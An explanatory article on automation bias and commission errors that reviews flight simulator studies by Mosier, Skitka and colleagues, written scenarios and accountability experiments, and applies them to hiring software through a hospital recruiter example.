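# Automation bias and commission errors: why people accept algorithmic output without checking it

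## What automation bias and commission errors are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing the available information oneself. Psychologists described it among airline pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied it among doctors, recruiters and officials. It matters wherever an organisation uses software to score or diagnose and relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

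Suppose a hospital recruiter needs an intensive care nurse with at least five years' experience. Her selection software ranks forty applicants by suitability, with applicant A first and applicant B ninth. Both CVs are open beside the list, and they show that A has two years in intensive care and B has eight. She invites the top five to interview, including A, and rejects B.

The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes recruitment dashboards that filter applicants' data, highlight keywords and present each person's suitability as a ranking list or a diagram. Such scores can be wrong. Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI lacked obvious information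 but still scored higher than human-written ones.

### The basic terms

A decision aid is any system that alerts, scores, ranks, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the final decision. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who named automation bias in 1996, described it as treating a computer's prompts as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their 1998 paper with colleagues, *Automation Bias*, kept that wording. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In the hospital example, the ranked list replaces reading the CVs.

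The shortcut can produce two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation without checking it against available information or, as Skitka writes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, "in spite of contradicting indications". The recruiter's shortlist is an example. An omission error is missing a problem because the computer did not report it, such as when the software fails to flag an expired nursing licence and the recruiter doesn't notice the date on the CV.

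People who work without an aid also overlook expired licences, so researchers have to show that unaided people do so less often before blaming the aid. Skitka points out that commission errors have no such comparison group, because they are logically possible only when there is an aid to follow.

Definitions of commission error vary somewhat. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which applies these terms to AI agents that use other software, defines it as abandoning a correct judgement for an incorrect automated cue. Under this narrower definition, the recruiter makes this error only if she had already ranked B above A. The older definition also covers a recruiter who never formed her own view.

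### Four conditions for a commission error

A person makes a commission error when they follow an incorrect algorithmic recommendation even though information contradicting it was available and they could have used it.

Judging the output wrong requires a standard that does not come from the software. The hospital's standard is the five years in the job advertisement. If the post had no stated criteria and a colleague merely preferred B, nobody could call the ranking mistaken. Because a commission error always involves wrong output, a recruiter who never reads a CV makes none as long as the list happens to be right. A count of errors will therefore understate how common it is to accept output without checking it.

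The person must also have access to contradictory information. A recruiter who receives only names and scores has nothing to check the scores against, and if the result is bad, the fault lies with whoever designed the process. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat this condition as part of the concept. In their example, a pilot shows automation bias by following the navigation computer when the flight instruments plainly contradict it. A second pilot who follows the computer with no contrary evidence available does not show automation bias, even if both end up off course.

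Available information may be unusable in practice, so Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether someone with the expertise proper to the role could recognise it as contradictory "with optimal cognitive effort". They exclude cases in which design or workload makes this unreasonably demanding. A recruiter with one hour to review 400 CVs, for example, has nine seconds for each. They apply the same test to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of potential targets, and whose analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each name. Another writer had classed this as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that, if the analysts had no reasonable time to verify, the deaths resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. The test thus shifts blame from the people using the system to those who set the pace of work. It is hard to apply in borderline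 cases, because nobody works with optimal effort all day and there is no agreed threshold for how little time is unreasonable.

Finally, the person must have made the decision because of the output. If a recruiter invites A because they once worked together, the poor decision is her own, even if the aid also recommended A. Researchers often report a following rate, the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the aid's recommendation, but to tell influence from coincidence, they also need to know what the person would have decided without the aid.

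### Failing to look, failing to see, and discounting

These conditions establish that an error occurred, but not why. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three routes to such an error. The recruiter may have skipped verification, acting on the ranking without comparing it with independent information. She may have looked without seeing, with her eyes on the CV but without processing its content. Or she may have discounted what she read, understanding that B had four times A's experience but giving this less weight than the ranking.

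Other definitions make fewer distinctions. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a tendency to "disregard or not search for contradictory information" once people accept a computer's solution as correct. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people fail to consult accessible evidence, and strong automation bias when they attend to that evidence but still accept the system's output. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference, where a person treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than her own. Looking without seeing doesn't fit either label well, because the recruiter consulted the page but formed no conflicting judgement to set aside.

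All three routes end in the same shortlist, so we cannot tell from the decision alone which one the recruiter took, but the remedy depends on it. A prompt to open the CVs may help a recruiter who never looked at them, but it will do little for one who read them and believed the ranking anyway.

Some people follow an output they do not believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable for predicting future behaviour. They preferred to use the tools anyway because this lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A recruiter who must defend every departure from the list in writing may do the same. Her acceptance of A can meet all four conditions for a commission error, but it is caused by institutional pressure rather than automation bias.

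### Algorithmic bias, complacency and justified trust

Automation bias is a property of the user and is easily confused with algorithmic bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, distinguish the two. Algorithmic bias means outputs that advantage or disadvantage some people or groups without a justified reason. It can enter hiring software when developers train the software on past decisions that disfavoured women. Deleting applicants' sex from the data may not remove the bias, because attributes correlated with sex can act as proxies.

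The result may be a biased ranking, meaning an ordering or scoring of people that systematically favours one group over equally qualified members of another. Bias in the ranking is separate from the recruiter's automation bias. The ranking is biased whether or not anyone acts on it, and the recruiter would show the same automation bias if a clerical error had put B in ninth place. When both biases are present, the recruiter passes on discrimination that her check should have stopped. A recruiter may also accept a biased ranking because she shares its prejudice, and studies of biased rankings have to rule out this alternative explanation.

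Complacency is closer to automation bias. It means monitoring or verifying an automated system less than a stated standard requires. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), observed that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and proposed a single model for both. The two overlap when a person fails to check, but each can occur without the other. If hospital rules require the recruiter to read every shortlisted CV and she reads none, she is complacent even in a month when the software makes no mistakes. If she reads them all carefully and still prefers the wrong ranking, she makes a commission error without being complacent. The standard has to be set beforehand, because after a failure any amount of checking looks like too little.

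Automation bias also differs from trust in a good system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) restates a distinction from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, disuse is under-reliance, often caused by false alarms, and appropriate reliance is trust that matches the aid's actual reliability. Suppose the hospital's software picks the better of two applicants in 95 of 100 comparisons, and the recruiter, working alone, does so in 85. She makes 5 errors if she always follows the software and 15 if she ignores it. Each of the 5 may be a commission error, made with the contradicting CV open in front of her, but always following the software is still better than ignoring it. She could do better than either by overruling the software only where a CV plainly contradicts it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the checking takes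 and how much harm a wrong choice does.

A person who doubts her own judgement and defers to a system with a good record may be rational, which makes it harder to call discounting a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without confidence, that a small business is likely to be creditworthy, but then accepts a "high-risk" label from a scoring system. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular, gig-type incomes, and the applicant has such an income. They argue that deferring is biased here because the officer had good reason to trust the system less in this case. The argument is convincing for the loan officer but less so for a recruiter who knows only that the software is usually right, and in her case the line between bias and sensible deference remains unclear.

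### Levels of automation

The level of automation is how much of the decision-making the system does. Cummings describes a range from systems that only present the relevant data to systems that leave the operator out of the decision altogether. Manzey and colleagues summarise a common scheme that divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Automation can support each stage to a different degree. Hiring software might collect CVs, extract and score each applicant's experience, propose a shortlist, and send the invitations and rejections.

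A commission error requires a person who decides, so the term does not apply if the software rejects B by itself. In practice, whether a person decides depends on conduct as much as on design, because a nominal recommendation can work as a decision when nobody meaningfully reviews it. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment. It had spoken with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement.

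### Early explanations and present usage

Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick, whose flight simulator experiments established the field, offered three explanations of why people follow a computer that is wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) sets them out, partly from an interview with Skitka:

- People save mental effort. Scanning and cross-checking are work, and an aid that is usually right makes it easy to skip them.
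- People believe in the machine's superior judgement. They tend to conform to authority, and they may treat the computer as an authority that is smarter than they are.
- People share responsibility with the machine. Individuals tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and the computer can become another member of the group.

The explanations imply different behaviour by the hospital's recruiter. A recruiter who accepts the output to save effort would probably leave the CVs unread, while one who trusts the machine's judgement would probably read them but discount what she finds. If she accepts it because responsibility is shared, then accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else, should make her more careful.

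The first two explanations are still in use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that users may follow incorrect advice because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The report calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, and says the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

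Bengio and colleagues define automation bias more broadly than it was defined in 1996, as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Here "discounting" has to cover people who never looked at that information as well as people who looked and were unmoved. They discuss automation bias under risks to human autonomy because, they argue, it discourages active reasoning and verification and so weakens people's ability to form their own judgements. Alongside medical diagnosis, they describe a similar pattern in people who wrote with a chatbot's help and whose own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. This shift is not a commission error in the older sense, because an opinion need not be wrong by any independent standard, and the writer may have nothing like the open CV to check it against.

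## 1992 to 1999: Flight simulator studies of people following wrong instructions

### The hope of removing human error

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers introduced automation partly to prevent human mistakes. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, wrote that more than half of aircraft accidents were attributed to human error, and that designers were therefore tempted to "automate human error out of the system". Some devices had helped a great deal. After Congress required ground proximity warnings in 1974, far fewer aircraft flew into terrain, in the United States and worldwide. But Wiener and Curry doubted that automation could eliminate human error, and suspected that cockpits might already be too automated.

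They described several accidents that automation started. In one, a small airliner had just left Los Angeles when an automatic device feathered its right engine, turning the propeller blades edge-on to the air so that they no longer pulled. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine after a power loss. The right engine had not lost power, but a hose in the device's sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft fatally crashed into the Pacific.

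At Denver, a stall warning went off as a DC-9 reached take-off speed. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, but they abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway. This resembles a commission error because the crew acted on a false warning that their instruments contradicted. But they had only a split second to decide, and probably could not have used the contradicting information in time. Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

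Accident investigators cannot establish what the crew would have done without the device. In a simulator, researchers can give many crews the same fault and change only the equipment.

### Electronic checklists and the wrong engine

Pilots work through checklists at routine stages of a flight and in emergencies. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two electronic versions with a paper one in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The manual electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each item when they had completed it. The automatic version sensed the state of the aircraft and marked completed items without the crew acknowledging them. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg short-haul trip.

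Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, analysed how crews handled an engine emergency, apparently in the same simulation. In the scenario, as Mosier later described it, the crew take off after a warning about birds near the runway. During the climb, the fire light for the left engine comes on briefly and goes out. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and the checklist for a fire in the left engine opens automatically. Its steps include shutting down the engine. The engine instruments, however, show the left engine deteriorating for a few moments and then recovering, while the right engine rapidly gets worse. None of the electronic aids shows the right engine's decline. A crew who follow the checklist will shut down their better engine and have to return to the airport on one that barely works.

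According to Aviation Today, 75% of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the left engine, which was the wrong one, compared with 25% of the crews with the paper checklist. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey describe the left engine as not affected by fire. In Mosier's account, it did set off the fire warning, and shutting it down was wrong only because the other engine was in a worse state.

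The percentages come from very few crews. If the twelve crews were divided evenly among the three checklists, each group had four, and the result was three shutdowns in one group and one in another. With four shutdowns among eight crews, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in four. The result suggested a problem worth studying but could not establish its size.

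Mosier and colleagues concluded that automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information, because crews come to rely on the checklist for the state of the aircraft instead of checking the instruments. They also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who performed the steps from memory, and concluded that working from memory discourages information gathering too. Since a memorised drill involves no computer, part of the danger seems to lie in any procedure, such as an electronic checklist, that people can run through without stopping to look.

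Electronic checklists also prevent errors, a benefit that a single engine emergency could not show. Boorman (2001), in a paper from Boeing, listed mistakes that they guard against in abnormal situations, such as skipping a checklist, leaving it unfinished, following the wrong branch, or forgetting a step postponed until landing. When a fault message appears, the matching checklist is also added to the queue automatically, which keeps the crew from choosing the wrong one as long as the message identifies the right fault. In the bird strike scenario, the same feature directed the crew to the left engine.

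### A false fire warning

For their 1998 paper, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested about two dozen airline pilots who flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the warning message. During the flight, the warning message appeared, but the other indicators did not confirm a fire.

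Every pilot shut down the engine, breaking a rule they knew and agreed with. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdown could be defended as caution, since ignoring a real fire may be worse than losing a healthy engine on an aircraft that can fly without it, but the pilots themselves considered it the less safe choice.

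A rate of 100% in a sample of 24 doesn't show that every such pilot would shut down the engine. If only 88% would, all 24 pilots in a group would still do so about one time in twenty. The larger weakness is that nobody received the same false alarm from another source, such as a colleague or an old-fashioned fire bell. The result therefore shows that pilots act on a fire warning without confirming it, but not that they do so because a computer issued it.

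The pilots also missed 55% of the automation failures they had to notice themselves. This omission rate has a similar limitation, because the study had no group flying without the automation.

Of the pilots who shut down the engine, 67% remembered at least one further sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. They cited these signs as reasons for their decision. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it appeared again in a study published in 2001. She attributes it to false coherence, a tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there. She thinks experience can make this worse, because experienced pilots have firmer expectations of what accompanies a fire warning.

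False memories could arise in two ways. A pilot might glance at the engine display, expect signs of fire and mistake normal readings for abnormal ones. Or he might never check the display and fill in the missing signs when someone asks him to justify the shutdown. The 1998 data do not show which happened, but they do show that researchers cannot find out whether people checked simply by asking them, because many of these pilots sincerely described evidence that did not exist.

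### An experiment with 100 events

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added the missing comparison group in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka's report to NASA describes in detail. Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid, while the other half had only their instruments.

Each student worked alone at a computer running NASA software that imitates some of an airline pilot's tasks. The screen had four quarters. One displayed the aid's messages, for those who had it, and the other three each held a task:

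- In the tracking task, the student used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This ran without a break and took the most attention.
- In the waypoint task, a square representing the aircraft crossed a map. When it reached a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the button for that colour, as if radioing a position to the ground.
- In the gauge task, the student watched a set of gauges with red zones at both ends. If one gauge entered a red zone, the student pressed its button, and if three did so at once, the student pressed a reset button. A gauge that got no response returned to normal after ten seconds.

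After instruction and two five-minute practice runs, the students completed eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each. The trials contained 100 events: 22 waypoints, 22 triple-gauge resets and 56 single-gauge alerts. For 88 of these, the aid announced the event and recommended the correct response. For six, it gave no prompt, so students could make an omission error. For the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so anyone who followed it made a commission error.

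The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that all the other instruments were always accurate. Every aided student recalled the second point correctly afterwards. A student who found that the aid and a gauge disagreed therefore knew that the gauge was right. The pilots in 1998 had a possible excuse that these students lacked, because they might have thought their other fire indicators had failed.

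Skitka counted an omission error only if the student made no response. Pressing the wrong button did not count, because it showed that the student had noticed something. The omission figures are therefore conservative estimates of how much the students got wrong.

### How often students followed and missed

The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Skitka gives the distribution in percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of people in a group of 39:

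| Wrong instructions followed | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7 | 17.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 15.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 9 | 23.1% |
| 6 | 9 | 23.1% |

Students differed widely in how often they followed the wrong instructions. If each student had had the same 65% chance of following each one, about three of the 39 would have followed all six, but nine did. Ten students followed two or fewer, compared with an expected four or five. Some apparently checked the instruments fairly often and others hardly ever did, although they had all received the same warning.

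Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced identical events and Skitka scored them in the same way, so this comparison, unlike the earlier studies, supports the causal claim that having the aid made people worse at noticing what it did not announce.

The discussion in Skitka's report mistakenly gives the aided students' accuracy on these six events as 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is an accuracy of 59%. Aviation Today's account of the published paper gives the matching error rate of 41%. The 65% probably comes from a different measure, the share of wrong instructions that students followed.

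Laboratory conditions limit how far these rates apply elsewhere. The participants were students with about ten minutes of practice, and pressing the wrong button had no consequences. They also saw a fault roughly every five and a half minutes, far more often than an airline would tolerate. But it is hard to blame inexperience alone, because all the professional pilots in the 1998 study followed the false fire warning.

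### Whether the aid did more good than harm

The aided students still performed better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for the unaided students. The group means divide up as follows:

| Type of event | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
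| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka does not report the unaided group's score on the last six events. The 6.00 comes from subtracting the group's other scores from its total, with a difference of 0.01 from rounding. A perfect score is plausible because this group received no false instructions to follow.

With the aid, users gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve faults. Both figures are needed to judge the aid, because it improved performance overall but harmed it on the faults.

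Skitka observes that the aided students performed almost exactly as well as the aid itself, which was right in 88% of events. The breakdown does not support the inference that they simply copied it. A perfect copier would have scored 88 points on the events the aid got right and none on those it got wrong. The students lost about five points when the aid was right and gained 5.64 when it was wrong, so the two totals agree largely by coincidence. A student who matched the aided group when the aid was right and the unaided group when it was wrong would have scored nearly 95.

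The same figures allow an estimate of how unreliable the aid could become before it stopped being useful. On an event that the aid handled correctly, its users were 12.7 percentage points more likely to respond correctly than unaided students (94.4% against 81.6%, before rounding). On an event that it handled wrongly, they were 51.5 points less likely to do so (6.18 fewer correct responses over 12 events). If *f* is the share of events that the aid handles wrongly, gain and loss are equal when:

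12.7 × (1 − *f*) = 51.5 × *f*

This gives *f* = 12.7 ÷ 64.2, or about 20%. The aid was wrong in 12% of events in the experiment. If it had been wrong in more than about 20%, and the students' error rates had stayed the same, they would have done better without it.

The break-even point depends on the kind of fault. It would be about 25% if the aid's only fault were silence, and about 16% if its only fault were wrong instructions. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* supports the view that wrong advice is more harmful than silence. In that experiment, people ran a simulated process control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either gave wrong advice or stopped giving any. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

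The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that users' error rates stay the same. If an aid is wrong in a fifth of events, its users will probably notice and check it more often, so it could remain useful somewhat above a 20% fault rate. But a user who has seen no faults from a very reliable aid for months has little reason to keep checking, and may be more likely than the students were to miss the next one.

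The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If a mistake on a faulty event were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good even at the experiment's 12% fault rate. Missing one gauge alert in a laboratory is as serious as missing any other, but in a cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine can be far more serious than making a late radio call. A rise in average accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an aid has made flying safer.

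### What the students believed about the aid

The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but in a questionnaire after the session the students' average estimates were 81% and 82%. They believed that it went wrong about three times as often as it did, and most of them still followed most of its wrong instructions, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors.

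Skitka also correlated each student's answers with the number of errors that student made. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more commission errors (0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). So did students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate (0.59 and 0.44).

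The text of the report also says that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and Skitka calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". In her table of correlations, however, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer commission errors (−0.44). On this reading, the students who trusted the aid least were the most careful, and most of the contradiction disappears. It is still odd that the group as a whole rated the aid so low yet followed it so often.

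Handing over responsibility to the aid could explain this. A student might think the aid is often wrong and still regard watching the gauges as its job. The correlation of 0.66 fits that explanation but cannot confirm it, because the students answered the questions afterwards. A student who had spent an hour obeying the aid might well describe this as off-loading responsibility, whatever the original reason. The belief that the aid improved accuracy was also partly correct, because it did so on ordinary events.

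The experiment gives less support to the idea that people follow an aid to save effort. Students with the aid found the session just as difficult as those without it and reported trying just as hard. If they had shifted attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but tracking scores did not differ significantly between the groups. They may have saved attention without using it for anything, or the scores may have varied too much between individuals to show a modest gain.

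Skitka recorded which buttons the students pressed, but not where they looked. The omission errors suggest that students with the aid scanned the gauges less, since people without the aid missed almost nothing. The commission errors are harder to interpret. A false instruction about a gauge drew attention to that gauge, which was on the same screen and would have shown at a glance that the instruction was wrong. Students who obeyed may not have looked, or may have looked and followed the aid anyway. Skitka's later scenario studies addressed this question by showing people both readings at once.

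## 1997 to 2001: Whether people fail to check or discount what they see, and whether accountability helps

Skitka wanted to know whether people in the simulators had failed to look at their instruments or had read and discounted them, because a failure to look seemed easier to fix. Designers can make the contradictory information more prominent, and trainers can teach people to look for it. She expected remedies for discounting to be "very, very difficult if not impossible to construct".

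Her report to NASA describes three studies she designed to separate the two explanations. In each, people had to read what both the computer and the gauges showed before deciding.

### Three written scenarios

In one study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. In the scenario, they hear a bang, smell smoke and find the aircraft hard to handle. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Skitka modelled the scenario on the engine emergency that airline crews had handled with electronic checklists. Before choosing, each student answered questions about what the computer and the gauges indicated, so nobody could overlook or misread the gauges.

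Each student then decided 18 times which engine to shut down. The computer and the gauges were each correct 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. (The report gives the highest figure as 99% in some places.) Every combination came up once, so neither source was more reliable overall. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. A group of students who cared only about reliability would therefore average about zero, while a group who discounted the gauges would average well above zero.

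Two more studies used the same method with different stories. In one, 69 students imagined driving a new car whose computer and dashboard gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor, with a similar disagreement about its core.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer | Approximate 95% interval |
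|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 70 | +0.01 | 50.5% | 46% to 55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 43% to 56% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | +0.04 | 52% | 44% to 60% |

The percentages follow from Skitka's averages and the intervals from her standard deviations. Students did not favour the computer on average in any of the scenarios. The aeroplane and car results are consistent with at most a small preference for it, while the nuclear result is less precise. She concluded that people in the simulators had probably acted before consulting their gauges, rather than weighing the readings and dismissing them. She called this a "short-circuited" analysis.

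An average near zero can hide strong preferences that cancel out. In the aeroplane study, the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33, and Skitka inferred that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer. However, many students may have favoured one source only when the two were equally reliable. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in six, and the two were equally reliable in the other six. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer whenever the two were equal, would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges 6 times, for a score of (12 − 6) ÷ 18, or +0.33. A student who instead chose the gauges in the equal cases would score −0.33. This explanation would fit Skitka's finding that the great majority of choices went to the more reliable source when there was one.

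Skitka also looked for personality traits that predict who tends to side with the computer. Each study produced one weak correlation: closed-mindedness in the aeroplane study (0.26), intolerance of ambiguity in the car study (0.26) and a preference for order in the nuclear study (0.27). With about ten personality measures in each study, one such result could easily arise by chance. All three traits come from the same questionnaire, which measures how much people want a quick and definite answer, so the pattern may be meaningful. But no single trait predicted siding with the computer in more than one study, and Skitka did not regard any of them as a replicated finding.

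### A preference for doing something

The scenarios also tested whether pilots in the simulator had shut down the engine because they preferred action to inaction, not because they preferred the computer. The simulator results could reflect either preference, since the fire warning called for action while the normal engine readings implied leaving the engine alone.

In the aeroplane scenario, both sources called for shutting down an engine, so a preference for action could not affect the choice. In the car and nuclear scenarios, Skitka had only one source call for action. Half the students read that the computer had detected overheating while the gauges were normal, and the other half read that the gauges showed overheating while the computer had detected none.

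Here the students clearly preferred whichever source reported a problem. When the reactor's computer recommended an emergency shutdown, the average score was +0.36, meaning students followed the computer in 68% of their choices. When the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed, the average was −0.38, and students followed the gauges in 69%. They shut down the reactor about equally often in both cases. In the car study, the same preference appeared in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was when the gauges were at their most reliable and the computer at its least, and students followed the gauges whatever they showed.

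The strength of the preference depended on what could go wrong. Students were inclined to stop the car in a safe, familiar neighbourhood, but had no clear preference in one they knew was dangerous. They were more inclined to shut down the reactor if overheating could release radioactivity than if overheating posed no danger to health.

Skitka calls this an action bias, because students sometimes followed the less reliable source when it called for action. That isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the reactor's computer is right 80% of the time and signals overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and look normal. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that overheating was as likely as not beforehand. The probability of this disagreement is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the core is overheating and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is not, so the chance that it is overheating is 0.08 ÷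 0.26, or about 31%. Shutting down is the better choice if a missed overheating would be more than 2.25 times (0.18 ÷ 0.08) as bad as a needless shutdown. Real reactors overheat far more rarely than this, which makes the required ratio much higher, but a release of radioactivity may well be that much worse than several hours without electricity.

A preference for action could explain part of what happened in the simulators, especially the response to the false fire warning, but not all of it. In the 1999 experiment, students had learned to press a reset button when three gauges entered the red zone together, but Skitka writes that they were prone to follow the aid's instruction to press a different button. Both responses were actions, so a preference for action can't explain why students followed the aid. The preference also doesn't apply to the hospital recruiter choosing between applicants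 A and B or the pilot deciding which engine to shut down, because both have to act whichever option they choose.

### What a written scenario leaves out

Skitka argued against discounting by elimination. Students who had both readings in front of them didn't favour the computer, so Skitka inferred that people who followed it in a simulator must not have seen the other reading. But the written scenarios removed other pressures besides the need to look. The students didn't have to hold a joystick steady or respond within ten seconds, and they hadn't developed a habit of obeying the computer after a run of correct instructions. Its message was also just another sentence on the page, whereas in a cockpit, as Skitka acknowledges, it may be so prominent that it drowns out everything else.

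Stating the reliability of each source also changed what the study tested. People presumably discount a gauge because they believe the computer is more accurate. A student who has just read that the computer is correct 50% of the time and the gauges 80% has little reason to believe that. The result therefore shows that people can weigh a computer's output sensibly when they are told the odds for each decision. It is much weaker evidence about a recruiter whose vendor describes its software as highly accurate and who has no comparable figure for her own reading of a CV.

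People may also look at a reading without taking it in. The scenarios prevented both this and failing to look, because the students had to answer questions about the readings. To tell the two failures apart, researchers needed a record of what people opened or looked at during the task.

### Making people answer for their decisions

If people could use the contradictory information but didn't consult it, they might need a stronger reason to do so, such as being accountable for their judgements. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviews earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to someone gave less weight to the information they had received first and processed information more thoroughly and self-critically. Both effects could be useful with a decision aid, because its output often arrives before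 the person has looked at anything else.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more. In the 1998 study with the false fire warning, the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had tried to make them so, double-checked more and made fewer errors. Every pilot shut down the engine, so the difference in errors must have been in the failures they noticed. Character or training might make a pilot both feel accountable and check his instruments, in which case imposing accountability on a careless colleague would achieve nothing.

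Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested imposed accountability more thoroughly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They divided 181 participants into five groups. One group was not accountable for anything, and the other four were each accountable for either overall performance, response accuracy, response speed, or tracking performance. Participants had to open a second screen to verify the aid's output, so the researchers could count how often they checked.

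Participants who were accountable for overall performance or for accuracy made fewer errors than those who were not accountable, and they opened the second screen more often. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce errors. All four accountable groups expected to be judged, so that expectation was evidently not enough by itself. Accountability helped only when it covered verification. A recruiter who has to explain to her manager why a post stayed vacant for six weeks is accountable for speed, like the participants in the speed group.

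The groups that looked at the second screen more made fewer errors, which supports the idea that some commission errors come from a failure to look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick nevertheless did not go as far as the NASA report's conclusion. They attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, but commission errors to people both neglecting the available information and believing that the aid's judgement is better than their own. The second cause makes discounting part of the explanation again.

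The two conclusions are compatible if belief in the aid mainly affects whether people look at other information. Someone who thinks the computer knows better has less reason to open the second screen, so the same belief that would make him discount a gauge can stop him from reading it. The written scenarios could not test this because participants had no choice about reading the information. Counting opened screens shows that a participant called up the information, not that he read it. If he then followed the wrong instruction, he may have failed to take in the information or may have discounted it. Accountability doesn't settle the matter either, since by Wilkins's account Skitka, Mosier and Burdick understood it as a pressure both to take in more information and to combine it in more complex ways, and any improvement could come from either.

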